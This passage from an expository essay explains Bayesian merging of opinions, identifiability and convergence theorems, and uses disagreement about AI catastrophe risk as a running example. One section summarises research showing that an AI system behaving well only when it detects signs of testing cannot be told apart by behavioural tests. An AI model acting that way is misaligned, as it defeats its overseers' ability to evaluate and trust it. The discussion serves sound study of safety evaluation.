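Thirty signals are enough to distinguish a share near 70% from one near 30%, which is all either agent needs to accept the claim, but far too few to distinguish 70% from 72%. Ben loses confidence only when the evidence is precise enough to show that the signals differ slightly from what he expected. Two agents can therefore agree closely at one stage of an inquiry and diverge as more evidence arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the period of close agreement can be arbitrarily long if the doubts are small enough. In their calculation, with agents who are 99.9% sure of the share to within a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gap starts to grow again after about thirty signals and approaches 5/9.

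### Whether likelihoods can be learned

A likelihood is itself an opinion, and a disagreement about likelihoods can be restated as a disagreement about priors. In the simple example, the agents' uncertainty about the signal can go into the hypotheses, which gives four of them: the claim is true and the share is 70%, true and 30%, false and 70%, or false and 30%. Each hypothesis specifies exactly how probable an "up" is, so the agents can disagree only about their priors, now over four hypotheses instead of two. It does not follow that evidence will wash out this disagreement whenever it would wash out a disagreement about the original two.

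But evidence reduces disagreement only about hypotheses that predict different evidence. A long series with 70% "up" eliminates the two hypotheses with a share of 30%. The other two give the same probability as each other to every possible series, so their likelihood ratio is always 1, and each agent's odds between them stay at their prior value. The polling experts' disagreement also came from how they divided a broad claim into specific ones, but they are in a better position because the election will reveal which candidate wins.

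Agents can learn likelihoods if they find out how earlier cases turned out and can compare those outcomes with the earlier signals. Suppose two doctors disagree about a medical test. One expects two thirds of patients with a disease to test positive and one third of those without it, while the other expects the reverse. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the disease for the first doctor and 1/2 for the second. Suppose each holds these expectations about as firmly as if they rested on six earlier patients with the disease and six without it. Biopsies then identify 100 patients with the disease, 70 of whom had tested positive, and 100 without it, 30 of whom had tested positive. The doctors' likelihood ratios become about 2.3 and 2.1, so both now treat a positive result as evidence for the disease, and of nearly the same strength.

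The biopsies matter because they separate the patients into two groups whose condition everyone knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if there were only one possible state, their model would be the same as Bruno de Finetti's classic model, in which beliefs converge to the observed frequency of the signals. The doctors are in that position within each group. Without biopsies, they would see only that half of all the patients tested positive, which fits both of their readings equally well. Collecting more test results, or choosing which patients to test, would help only if it gave them a way to tell the groups apart.

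The method also needs many cases that resemble the one in dispute. Engineers can use it to find out whether AI systems that fail a certain safety test go on to misbehave in use, because they can observe both the test and the behaviour. But there is no collection of past worlds in which AI did or did not cause an existential catastrophe, so they have no way to measure how often such misbehaviour comes before one. People could therefore come to agree about what a test implies for the behaviour of AI systems but still disagree about the risk of catastrophe it implies.

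### When the evidence is itself uncertain

In all these examples, the agents agree about what they have observed, even if they disagree about what it means. Observations can be uncertain too. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gives the example of someone in a dimly lit room who cannot be sure of the colour of a piece of furniture. Bayes' rule does not cover this case, because it applies only when an agent becomes certain of some piece of evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. If a glimpse leaves an agent with a probability of q that the evidence E is true, then

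new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

Suppose an agent thinks that a chair is 90% likely to be an antique if it is green and 20% likely otherwise. If a glimpse leaves the agent 70% sure that the chair is green, the new probability that it is an antique is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69%. If the glimpse made the agent certain that the chair is green, this calculation would reduce to ordinary Bayesian updating.

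Jeffrey's rule does not specify how the agent arrives at q. Huttegger describes this step as a black box, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent has learned something or has changed their mind for no good reason. Building on work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, he proved that a set of possible changes could come from learning some proposition, perhaps one the agent cannot put into words, only if the agent's present probabilities are a weighted average of the possible later ones.

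The test limits how differently people can read the same evidence. The concerned agent in the invented example starts at 20% and would move to 33% after a year with a report of deception and to 11% after a year without one. This agent thinks a report is 40% likely, and 0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 11% ≈ 20%, so the agent passes. The sceptical agent, who reads the reports the opposite way, also passes. But an agent who starts at 20% and would move to 33% after a year with a report and to 25% after a year without one fails, because no weighted average of 33% and 25% is as low as 20%. Such an agent treats every possible outcome as support for the same conclusion, which no evidence could justify.

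Agents who use Jeffrey's rule sometimes merge. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid", meaning roughly that it fixes the new probability of what the agents observed regardless of their earlier opinions. According to Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, the theorem requires absolute continuity and requires both agents to give the evidence the same probabilities at every stage. Their later probabilities for the evidence must also equal their present ones on average, and must not move too far from their priors. The agents' opinions then merge, and their probability for any given claim converges, though perhaps to 80%, say, instead of 0 or 1, because the evidence never becomes certain.

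Huttegger found that merging generally fails when the evidence is "fluid", meaning that an agent's new probability for the observation depends partly on the old one. Suppose a glimpse of the chair multiplies each agent's odds that it is green by 7/3. An agent who started at 50% moves to 70%, while one who started at 10% moves to about 21%. Although they had the same experience, they do not share evidence in the sense the theorem requires.

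Evidence would not be fluid if everyone responded to an observation in a way that did not depend on their starting point, but an agent who simply adopted the probability that the latest glimpse suggested would discard all the earlier ones. Averaging old and new opinions makes the result depend on the order in which they arrive. Someone at 40% who splits the difference with a columnist at 80%, and then with one at 20%, ends at 40%, while reading the columnists in the other order leads to 55%. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that the order should not matter, since the reader has the same information in the end, and they show that this requirement counts against splitting the difference. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor for each source meets the requirement, but the result then depends on the prior, which makes the evidence fluid.

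Fluid evidence, like ordinary evidence, can still bring agents together if enough of it accumulates, but it may fade too quickly to do so. Suppose the first of an endless series of glimpses doubles the odds of some claim, the second is worth half a doubling, the third a quarter, and so on. Together they are worth two doublings. An agent who started at 20% would approach 50% but never pass it, and an agent who started at 0.12% would never pass 0.48%.

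## When the evidence never settles the question

Ann and Ben could not settle their disagreement because neither was sure what the signals meant. But agents can also fail to settle a disagreement when they know, and agree on, exactly what every observation means. This happens if the observations are irrelevant to the disputed question, provide only weak evidence about it, or come too late.

### What identification requires

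Two rival hypotheses are not identified if they give every observation the same probability, because even an endless run of observations would not settle which is true. Suppose either Carol or Dan bent a coin, and both would have bent it so that it lands heads one time in three. Every toss then has the same probability whoever bent the coin, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays at 1. An agent who began by thinking Carol four times as likely as Dan to have bent it will still think so after a million tosses.

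The agent's probability that Carol bent the coin can still change a lot. Suppose one agent starts with 50% on a fair coin, 40% on Carol and 10% on Dan. If the coin is bent, enough tosses will all but rule out a fair coin, and the agent's probabilities will approach 80% for Carol and 20% for Dan. A second agent, who also starts with 50% on a fair coin but has 10% on Carol and 40% on Dan, will approach 20% and 80%. Their disagreement about Carol grows from 30 percentage points to 60, even though they agree on every likelihood and neither gave any hypothesis a probability of zero.

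San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, use a case with the same likelihoods to show that the data update only the identified part of an opinion. Here that part is whether someone bent the coin. The probability that Carol did it is the probability that someone did, multiplied by a fraction that stays at 80% for the first agent and 20% for the second. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes such fractions as an unavoidable drawback of analysing a model that is not identified, because the data are always uninformative about some quantities.

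Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification "causes no real difficulty" for Bayesians. He was right that Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but San Martín and González object that the answer is easy to misread. Someone who saw the first agent go from 40% to 80% might think the tosses were evidence against Carol in particular, when they had shown only that the coin was bent.

The first agent's probability for Carol converges to 80% rather than to 0 or 1. Huttegger explains the general rule in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*. An agent's probability for a claim is a martingale, like the ratio in the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so it almost surely converges. Its limit is the probability the agent would give the claim after seeing the whole stream of evidence. That limit is 0 or 1 if the stream settles the claim, and may be anything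 in between if it does not.

When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, an unknown quantity is identified if no two of its possible values give the observations the same distribution. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that identification is then enough for an agent's posterior to concentrate around the true value. The long-run frequencies determine the distribution, and the distribution determines the value. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem allows exceptions only on a set of values to which the agent's prior gives probability 0, but for a dogmatic agent that set can include every value except one.

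A dogmatic prior can also make a question look settled when the evidence has not settled it. In another of San Martín and González's examples, an agent takes measurements that depend on the size of an unknown number but not on its sign. Endless measurements might show that the number is either 3 or −3. An agent who had given negative numbers probability 0 would become certain that it was 3, and one who had given positive numbers probability 0 would become certain that it was −3. An agent who had merely considered negative numbers very improbable would always keep some doubt about the sign.

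### Evidence that arrives too late

Some hypotheses differ only in their predictions about events that come too late for the answer to be useful. Suppose a dam will either burst in its fiftieth year or never burst, and will show no sign of weakness beforehand in either case. The hypothesis that it will burst is identified, since fifty years of observation would settle it. But the likelihood ratio is 1 for the first forty-nine years, so agents who start with probabilities of 20% and 0.12% that the dam will burst keep them until it bursts or the fiftieth year passes without a flood.

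The claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is identified in the same formal sense, because what happens by 2100 will settle it. But convergence in 2100 would be of little use to anyone deciding what to do now, so the practical question is whether the rival hypotheses predict different things before then.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, finds a similar problem in safety tests of AI systems. A system that always behaves as its developers intend and one that does so only when it detects signs of a test would produce the same test results, so passing the tests would not favour either hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro proves that if systems can respond to signs of testing in this way, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that all fit the results. The tests can still expose a system that misbehaves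 during them, but the observations that would distinguish these two systems come from outside the tests, perhaps after release.

### What quiet years show

Other hypotheses differ at every step, but by so little that learning which is true takes longer than anyone can wait. Suppose one hypothesis implies a 1% chance of disaster each year and the other implies none. Ten years pass without a disaster. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.904. If an agent initially gave the first hypothesis a probability of 20%, its odds fall from 0.25 to 0.226, and its probability falls to 18.4%.

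A decade without a disaster has therefore lowered the agent's probability by less than two percentage points. Halving the odds takes about 69 years without a disaster. A single disaster would raise the probability to 100%, because the safe hypothesis rules disasters out. At the start, the agent gave a disaster within ten years a probability of 1.9%. The agent's starting probability must equal the average of its possible later ones, so this small chance of an 80-point rise exactly balances the large chance of a 1.6-point fall.

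How much quiet years show depends on the yearly risk that the dangerous hypothesis implies:

| Yearly risk if the hypothesis is true | After 10 quiet years | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| 1% | 18.4% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.13% | less than 0.001% |
| None until a threshold not yet reached | 20% | 20% | 20% |

NASA's engineers and managers had a real dispute of this kind over the safety of the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years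 and expect to lose only one.

Flights could do little to resolve such a dispute unless one ended in an accident. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right would still give the engineers' figure a probability of 44% after 25 safe flights. One loss would then multiply the odds by 1,000, to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers' figure.

The last row of the table describes a disaster that can happen only after some threshold has been passed, such as AI systems becoming capable enough to cause it. Until then, a quiet year has a probability of 100% under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior stays at 20%. A sceptic is therefore wrong to cite these years as evidence of safety, and a concerned person is wrong to think that holding the same view through them has made it more credible.

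A threshold could also become an excuse, if people who expect disaster move it further into the future whenever nothing happens. Bayes' rule permits some of this movement, but it also lowers the agent's total probability for the dangerous hypothesis. Suppose an agent divides the 20% equally between two versions of that hypothesis. In the first, the world has already passed the threshold and faces a 10% risk each year. In the second, the threshold is fifty years away. After ten quiet years, the agent's probability for the first version has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and its probability for the second has risen to nearly 11%. The agent now thinks the later threshold is much more likely than the earlier one, but the total has fallen from 20% to about 14%. Someone who postponed the threshold and kept the total at 20% would be ignoring the evidence against the earlier date.

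### When the process changes

A threshold is one example of a change in the process that produces the evidence. After such a change, past observations may be strong evidence of how the process used to work but weak evidence of how it will work next. Suppose two agents have watched a thousand tosses of a coin and agree that it lands heads 70% of the time. They then learn that someone will replace it with another coin, which one agent expects to land heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The old tosses are equally probable whichever agent is right about the new coin, so more of them would not have reduced the disagreement.

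These agents will soon learn about the new coin by watching it, unless someone keeps replacing it. Suppose a claim may be true in one period and false in the next, and each period lasts for ten observations of the two-thirds-to-one-third signal described earlier. At the start of each period, the concerned agent returns to 20% and the sceptical agent to 0.12%. In a period when the claim is true, ten observations double the odds a little over three times on average, which takes the agents to about 72% and 1.2%.

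Even here, the agents could learn something by comparing periods. The concerned agent expects the claim to be true in one period out of five, and the sceptical agent in about one out of 830. If both were open to revising these figures and the periods were similar in kind, a hundred periods would provide strong evidence about which figure was closer to the true frequency. Past frequencies are less relevant only to the extent that the next period differs from all the earlier ones.

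The economist Mordecai Kurz built a theory of financial markets on this kind of disagreement. *On rational belief equilibria* (Kurz 1994) assumes that investors have enough data to learn how often every pattern of prices and other quantities occurs in the long run. They still do not learn the true process, because those frequencies are averages over periods, which Kurz calls regimes, in which the economy worked differently. The age of steamships was a long regime that contained many shorter ones. Investors may work out what a regime was like once it has lasted long enough, but they do not learn from it what the next one will be like.

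In an example from *Endogenous Uncertainty and Rational Belief Equilibrium* (Kurz, 1999), the ratio of a share index's price to its companies' earnings is at a forty-year high. One investor calculates that the ratio went higher in only 7.8% of similar past cases, gives a further rise a probability of 7.8%, and sells. Another investor has the same data but thinks the companies will become more productive, which would make the historical record a poor guide. This investor gives a rise a probability of 60% and buys.

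Kurz counts both as rational, provided that their theories would reproduce the observed frequencies in the long run. This rules out permanent optimism. The second investor may put the probability at 60% today, but must put it below the historical frequency at other times, so that the differences average out. Investors who meet this standard and go on disagreeing must therefore keep changing their forecasts.

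But the standard is very lenient. Kurz would not call an investor irrational for predicting that the Dow Jones index will fall by more than 500 points in the first week of October in each of the next ten years, if the investor's theory had the right long-run properties. Yet an investor who gave any serious weight to a rival theory would drop that prediction after a few Octobers without such a fall. Kurz's test compares a theory only with long-run frequencies, whereas Bayes' rule also considers how well the theory predicted each event. The changing economy therefore prevents agreement only about regimes that have not begun or that end before enough evidence has accumulated.

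Kurz also assumes that the long-run frequencies exist. This requires regimes to come and go without any lasting drift that investors cannot correct for. A change that happens only once has no long-run frequency for anyone's theory to match.

### How intermediate predictions can help

People who hold long-run hypotheses often reply that they don't have to wait until the end to test them, because the hypotheses also have implications for the near future. Testing those implications can help even when more of the existing evidence would not, since whether the hypotheses can be told apart depends on what kind of evidence is available.

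The two doctors in the earlier example needed biopsies to learn how to interpret their test, but doctors can sometimes do without them. Suppose that 26% of a population test positive for a disease, and that nobody knows how accurate the test is. Perhaps 20% have the disease and the test is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, or perhaps 10% have it and the test is right 80% of the time, again for both groups. Both combinations produce exactly 26% positive results, so testing more people would not show which is correct.

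Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, explains how a different kind of data can. If doctors give everyone two tests, they get three independent frequencies but have five unknowns, which are the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test. If they divide the population into two groups with different rates of disease, they have six frequencies and six unknowns, which is generally enough to identify all of them. This works only if the groups' rates differ. In one of Gustafson's calculations, with 2,000 people and an overall disease rate of 30%, the typical error in estimating that rate is about 12 percentage points when the groups' rates differ by 10 points, and about half that when they differ by 20. The method also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which the doctors cannot check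 from the results because estimating the six unknowns takes all six frequencies.

For a long-run hypothesis about AI, the new kind of data would be an intermediate claim that events could settle within a few years. One such claim might be that AI systems which pass their safety tests will often act against their developers' wishes once in use. Suppose the concerned and sceptical agents hold these opinions, with figures invented for the example:

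| | Concerned agent | Sceptical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the intermediate claim | 40% | 10% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it is true | 45% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it is false | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Overall probability of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

If the intermediate claim proves false, the agents' probabilities drop to 3.3% and 0.02%, and most of the gap between them disappears. If it proves true, the probabilities rise to 45% and 1%. The sceptical agent's probability grows about eightfold, but the gap widens from 20 points to 44. In either case, the agents still disagree about what the behaviour of AI systems leads to, and more evidence about the same behaviour would not help resolve that disagreement.

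An intermediate prediction therefore counts as evidence about catastrophe only for someone whose probability of catastrophe depends on how it turns out. Two people might disagree strongly about when a certain chip factory will open, and the opening date would show which of them forecast it better. But if neither thinks the date bears on the danger, it should not change either person's probability of catastrophe. A prediction that AI systems will become more capable may be essential to the case for concern, but if everyone is already almost certain of it, its coming true would hardly change anyone's probability of catastrophe.

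The agents also need to say in advance how they would respond to each result. The concerned agent can justify rising to 45% after one result only if it was prepared to fall to 3.3% after the other. If the agents waited until they had seen the result to work out what their hypotheses implied, they would be counting the same evidence twice, like the people who fitted theories to past coin tosses.

Finally, the prediction must be precise enough for both sides to agree on whether it came true, and they must learn the answer while there is still time to act on it. "AI systems will become harder to control" fails the first requirement, because each side could interpret the same incident differently. A better version would specify the systems, the behaviour, how to measure it, how often it must occur for the prediction to count as true, and the date by which someone will check.

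## Whether the convergence theorems justify confidence

An agent who meets every condition of a convergence theorem assigns probability 1 to converging to the truth, but this is a fact about the agent's opinions and does not guarantee that the agent will converge. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, credits this complaint to Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) and John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), among others. On their view, the theorems show only that Bayesians see no chance of their own future opinions going astray, so we should not make too much of the theorems. Belot thinks the problem is worse and counts against Bayesianism itself.

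A dogmatic agent is the simplest example of the gap between being certain of converging to the truth and actually converging. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three is also certain of converging to the truth about its bias, because they think they already know it. If the coin is fair, they will never converge to the truth.

Agents who are not dogmatic can also have this problem, but only when each observation has infinitely many possible results. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when the number of possible results is finite, an agent who gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis will converge to it, except on runs of data that have probability 0 if that hypothesis is true. When the number is infinite, an agent can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, be certain at the start of converging to it, and still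 become certain of a different hypothesis as the evidence comes in.

### Belot's argument

In Belot's main problem, an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and must decide whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. A number is rational if its expansion eventually repeats the same block of digits forever, as 1/3 does in binary (0.010101…). Every finite run of digits could begin either a rational or an irrational number, so no finite evidence settles the question. The whole sequence would settle it, so the convergence theorem applies.

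Belot sets a low standard for success. The agent succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, their probability that the number is rational stays at or above one half when it is rational, and below one half when it is not. The other sequences form the agent's failure set.

An agent with no failures would have to be open-minded. Whatever digits have appeared, some continuation would have to bring the agent's probability for "rational" to at least one half, and another to bring it below one half. Otherwise the agent would at some point have made up their mind for good, and would be wrong about some of the ways the sequence could still go.

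But some sequence defeats every open-minded agent. Suppose an agent gives 50% to the digits being tosses of a fair coin for ever, which would almost surely produce an irrational number. The agent gives the other 50% to someone tossing the coin for a while and then writing 0s for ever, which would produce a rational one. The probabilities that the tossing stops after 0, 1, 2, … digits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each time a 1 appears, the agent learns that the tossing had not yet stopped, and the odds of "rational" fall to 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the position of the 1. If n + 1 zeros follow, the odds climb back to about 4 to 3. A sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on exploits this:

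| Digits so far | Latest digits | Probability of "rational" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 1 | 33% |
| 3 | two 0s | 58% |
| 4 | a 1 | 6% |
| 9 | five 0s | 57% |
| 10 | a 1 | 0.1% |
| 21 | eleven 0s | 57% |
| 22 | a 1 | 0.00002% |

The gaps between the 1s keep growing, so the digits never settle into a repeating block and the number is irrational. Yet the agent's probability for "rational" keeps returning to 57%. Belot says that such a sequence "flummoxes" the agent. The same method works against any open-minded agent, because there is always some further run of digits that would change such an agent's mind.

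Every agent therefore fails on some sequences. Belot shows that each agent fails on infinitely many, and that any finite run of digits begins one of them. The agent in the example also fails on 1/3, because 1s keep appearing in its expansion. Changing the prior to give every rational number some probability would fix that, but the agent would then fail on other irrational sequences.

For open-minded agents, the failure set is also large in a topological sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of digits of any finite length. A set of sequences is topologically large if the second player has a strategy that always puts the finished sequence in the set. The second player can always flummox the agent in the example by adding a 1 at each turn and then enough 0s to bring the agent's probability back above one half, so the set of flummoxing sequences is large.

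The agent must still give that whole set probability 0. The chance that a fair coin produces n + 1 zeros immediately after position n is 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹, and these chances have a finite sum over all positions, so the agent is certain that only finitely many such runs will occur. If the tossing stops, no more 1s appear and the agent's opinion stays settled.

Belot's last premise is that a reasonable person who knew all this might want to admit some chance of never finding the answer. A Bayesian cannot, because adopting a prior means being certain that it will succeed on this problem. Belot objects that the Bayesian account of rationality requires this certainty, an arrogance Belot calls "orgulity". Belot does not blame Bayesians for failing, and methods that do not use probabilities also fail on large sets of sequences.

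### Whether failures at infinity matter

Huttegger replies that nobody can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every question, and that a closed mind is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's bias is a rational number and gives every rational number from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1, a positive probability. After one head and one tail, the agent is certain that the tosses will never settle into all heads or all tails. This opinion is reasonable, even though no finite evidence entails it.

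Huttegger's main reply is that real agents only see finite sequences, and that infinite ones are an idealisation of very long ones. If an agent gives every finite run of digits a positive probability, then for any sequence on which they fail, and any finite number of digits, there is a sequence on which they succeed that starts with the same digits. The reverse is also true. No observation could therefore reveal to the agent that they were on a failing sequence.

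To make the idea precise, Huttegger uses a framework that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1948. It takes events, rather than endless sequences, as basic, and treats two events as the same if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly one of them happening. The failure set has probability 0, so in this framework it is the same as the impossible event, and convergence to the truth has no exceptions. Huttegger admits that this may look like hiding the failures even further, but replies that it follows from a sound principle of ignoring distinctions that we cannot make from finitely many observations.

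The construction ignores more than that, because what it removes depends on the agent's prior. An agent who is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three would remove every sequence in which the long-run proportion of heads is one half, although ten thousand tosses would make the difference obvious to almost anyone else. Huttegger accepts that the framework amplifies differences of opinion between agents. The framework can therefore justify an agent's confidence only to people who already rule out the same possibilities.

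Huttegger's claim that the arrogance appears only at infinity is better supported. Bayesians can admit a chance of being badly wrong up to any given date, but not a chance of never recovering. In another of Belot's examples, a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day. Whatever the forecasts are, every one will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points if it snows on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster must give probability 0 to this pattern continuing for ever, but may give a probability of up to about one in a million to its lasting twenty days.

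### Dropping countable additivity

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument applies only to agents whose probabilities are countably additive. An agent whose probabilities are not can be certain that something will happen on some date while giving probability 0 to each particular date. Such an agent can be coherent and still expect not to converge on the truth.

A coin that changes its bias once shows how. Its chance of landing heads either rises from 10% to 90% or falls from 90% to 10%. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to each possibility, and a probability of 0 to the change happening on any particular toss. The agent is therefore certain, after any number of tosses, that the change is still to come.

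Suppose the first story is true and the change comes after 100 tosses, 90 of which landed tails. By then the agent is almost certain of the first story. The coin then starts landing mostly heads, but the agent is still sure that nothing has changed, so it counts each head as evidence for the second story. After another 120 tosses, 108 of them heads, the odds in favour of the second story are nearly two million billion to one. The agent keeps growing more certain that the coin will end up landing heads 10% of the time, although the coin has already settled permanently at 90%. The agent can work this out before the first toss, so it assigns probability 1 to becoming certain of a falsehood.

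Elga's own example concerns the claim that the proportion of heads settles at 90%. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) finds that his agent too is certain to converge to the wrong answer. Belot asked only that rational agents be free to give failure some probability, and agents like these are. One could also drop a requirement other than countable additivity. Huttegger notes in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that agents with imprecise probabilities, who hold a range such as 20% to 60% instead of a single figure, also escape the certainty of converging.

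An agent who gives up countable additivity in order to be humble about reaching the truth also loses a general reason to expect agreement, because, as described earlier, some finitely additive opinions never merge even with compatible ones.

### Modesty, consensus and deception

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Rafael Stern argued instead, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), that topological size is a bad guide to what people should take seriously. Suppose the digits in the two-player game record coin tosses. After the first 100 tosses, the second player can add 9,900 heads, which brings the proportion of heads to at least 99%, and then 980,000 tails, which brings it down to about 1%. If the second player does something similar at every turn, the proportion of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 for ever. The set of such sequences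 is therefore topologically large, and an agent who gave probability 1 to every large set would have to be certain that the proportion of heads will never settle. Gong and colleagues add that no tosses could change this agent's mind, not even a million with the proportion close to one half throughout.

This is a strong objection to using topological size as a standard, but Belot's argument can rest on a weaker premise. Belot acknowledges that every countably additive prior gives probability 0 to some topologically large set, and objects only that agents have reason to care about the failure set. They might want to allow some chance of failure even if the failure set were small.

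Cisewski and her colleagues proposed a different standard of modesty, based on consensus, under which rival opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their dispute. This suits science better than a rule about endless sequences, but it concerns whether agents will agree rather than whether they will find the truth. Agents who share an incomplete list of hypotheses, as in the earlier fair coin example, can agree on a false one.

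In 2019, Nielsen and Stewart tried to combine Elga's reply with Belot's standard. They called an agent reasonably modest if it gives positive probability to every topologically large failure set, and they showed that some finitely additive agents meet this definition. Gong and colleagues object that such agents can meet it without actually being modest.

Their main case is an agent who mixes two opinions, weighted, say, 90% and 10%. The larger part is an ordinary countably additive opinion that gives probability 0 to the proportion of heads swinging chaotically for ever. The smaller part is finitely additive and gives probability 1 to every topologically large set, including the set of chaotic sequences, so the agent starts with a probability of 10% for chaos. The smaller part also gives probability 1, at every stage, to the tosses so far matching one particular sequence. As soon as a toss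 departs from that sequence, the evidence eliminates the smaller part, and the agent's probability for chaos falls to 0 and stays there. If the tosses are in fact chaotic, the agent is now certain of a falsehood, an outcome to which the agent gave a 10% chance at the start.

Gong and colleagues call opinions deceptive when they converge to certainty in a falsehood. They consider this worse than being flummoxed, because an agent who keeps changing their mind can at least notice that something is wrong. Being certain of a falsehood feels the same as being certain of a truth and leads to the same decisions. If the agent had to bet against chaos after the first few hundred tosses, the 10% chance of deception they once acknowledged would not affect the stakes they accepted.

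The objection shows that giving failure a positive probability isn't enough to make an agent modest in practice. It does less to defend the countably additive agent, who can be deceived in the same way. An agent who starts out certain that the proportion of heads will settle stays certain throughout a sequence in which it never does. Both agents would make the same mistake on such a sequence, though one of them had allowed for that mistake beforehand.

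### Testing forecasters by betting

All these replies concern what agents may believe about their own success. Another approach compares forecasts with what happens, without relying on anyone's prior. Vovk's *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2024) does this by adding a gambler to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

Two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the whole future. A gambler starts with £1 against each of them, may buy or sell bets at the prices their probabilities imply, and must never go into debt. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning that £1 into £100, so large winnings discredit the forecaster. Vovk proved that the gambler has a strategy guaranteeing that either the total variation distance between the forecasts goes to 0 or the gambler's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit.

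*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) covers in detail the simplest case, in which forecasts are made one toss at a time. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads 50% and the other always gives it 80%. The gambler's bets against the first multiply the stake by 4/3 after heads and by 2/3 after tails, which is fair at 50%. The bets against the second multiply the stake by 5/6 after heads and by 5/3 after tails, which is fair at 80%. Each toss therefore multiplies the product of the two stakes by 10/9, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses the product is about 38,000, so at least one of the stakes must exceed £190.

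| Heads in 100 tosses | Stake against the 50% forecaster | Stake against the 80% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | less than 1p | £14 million |
| 65 | £91 | £415 |
| 80 | £3 million | 1p |

In the middle row, the coin behaves as neither forecaster expected, and the bets largely discredit both. The strategy for forecasts of the whole future works similarly. Whenever the two forecasts differ sufficiently, the gambler chooses enough observations for the difference to show and bets on all of them together.

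Miller and Sanchirico's proof also turned disagreement into bets, but their conclusion was about what each agent believes. Vovk's version guarantees that, for every possible sequence of observations, two forecasters who keep disagreeing cannot both keep matching the facts. It does not require absolute continuity, and the forecasters need not follow Bayes' rule or any other consistent method.

The result does not guarantee that a forecaster who escapes the gambler is right, because the strategy has nothing to bet on when two forecasters make the same mistake. The bets also pay out only if the forecasters accept what has happened. Vovk gives the example of two forecasters who never treat any observation as certain and never change their probabilities. The prices of the bets then never move, so the gambler wins nothing and the forecasters disagree as much as they did at the start. And when the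 data do not settle a claim, as in the disagreement between Ann and Ben, no bet on the data can discredit either side.

### Exposing an uninformed expert

The gambler compares two forecasters, but people often have only one expert to judge. Pomatto and colleagues found that whether they can do so depends on whether the expert is restricted to opinions of a kind that merges.

In their model, Bob claims to be an expert and announces probabilities for the entire future. Alice has already published a test that specifies, for each opinion, the data that would lead her to reject it. She wants an expert who reports the true probabilities to have at least a 95% chance of passing. But Bob may know nothing and choose his announcement strategically to pass, perhaps at random from a list of opinions.

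Suppose first that Alice accepts only opinions that merge with every opinion absolutely continuous with respect to them, which Pomatto and colleagues call the Blackwell–Dubins property. She can then use a simple test. She picks one sequence, such as endless heads, and rejects an opinion if the data match that sequence for so long that the opinion gave such a run a probability below 5%. An expert who says the coin is fair fails if the first five tosses are heads, and one who gives heads 90% fails if the first 29 are. An honest expert has less than a 5% chance of failing. Even if Bob chooses at random between these two opinions, or among any finite number of others, a long enough run of heads will discredit them all.

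Now suppose that Bob may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, including those that are only finitely additive. Some of these give probability 1 to every finite run of heads and probability 0 to endless heads, so Alice's test would never reject them. Pomatto and colleagues proved that, for any test that passes honest experts at least 95% of the time, Bob can choose his opinion at random in a way that passes with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the data turn out to be.

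The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and nature in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If Bob knew how nature generated the data, he could pass by announcing the true probabilities. A minimax theorem then implies that he can do almost as well without that knowledge by drawing his opinions at random from a suitable distribution.

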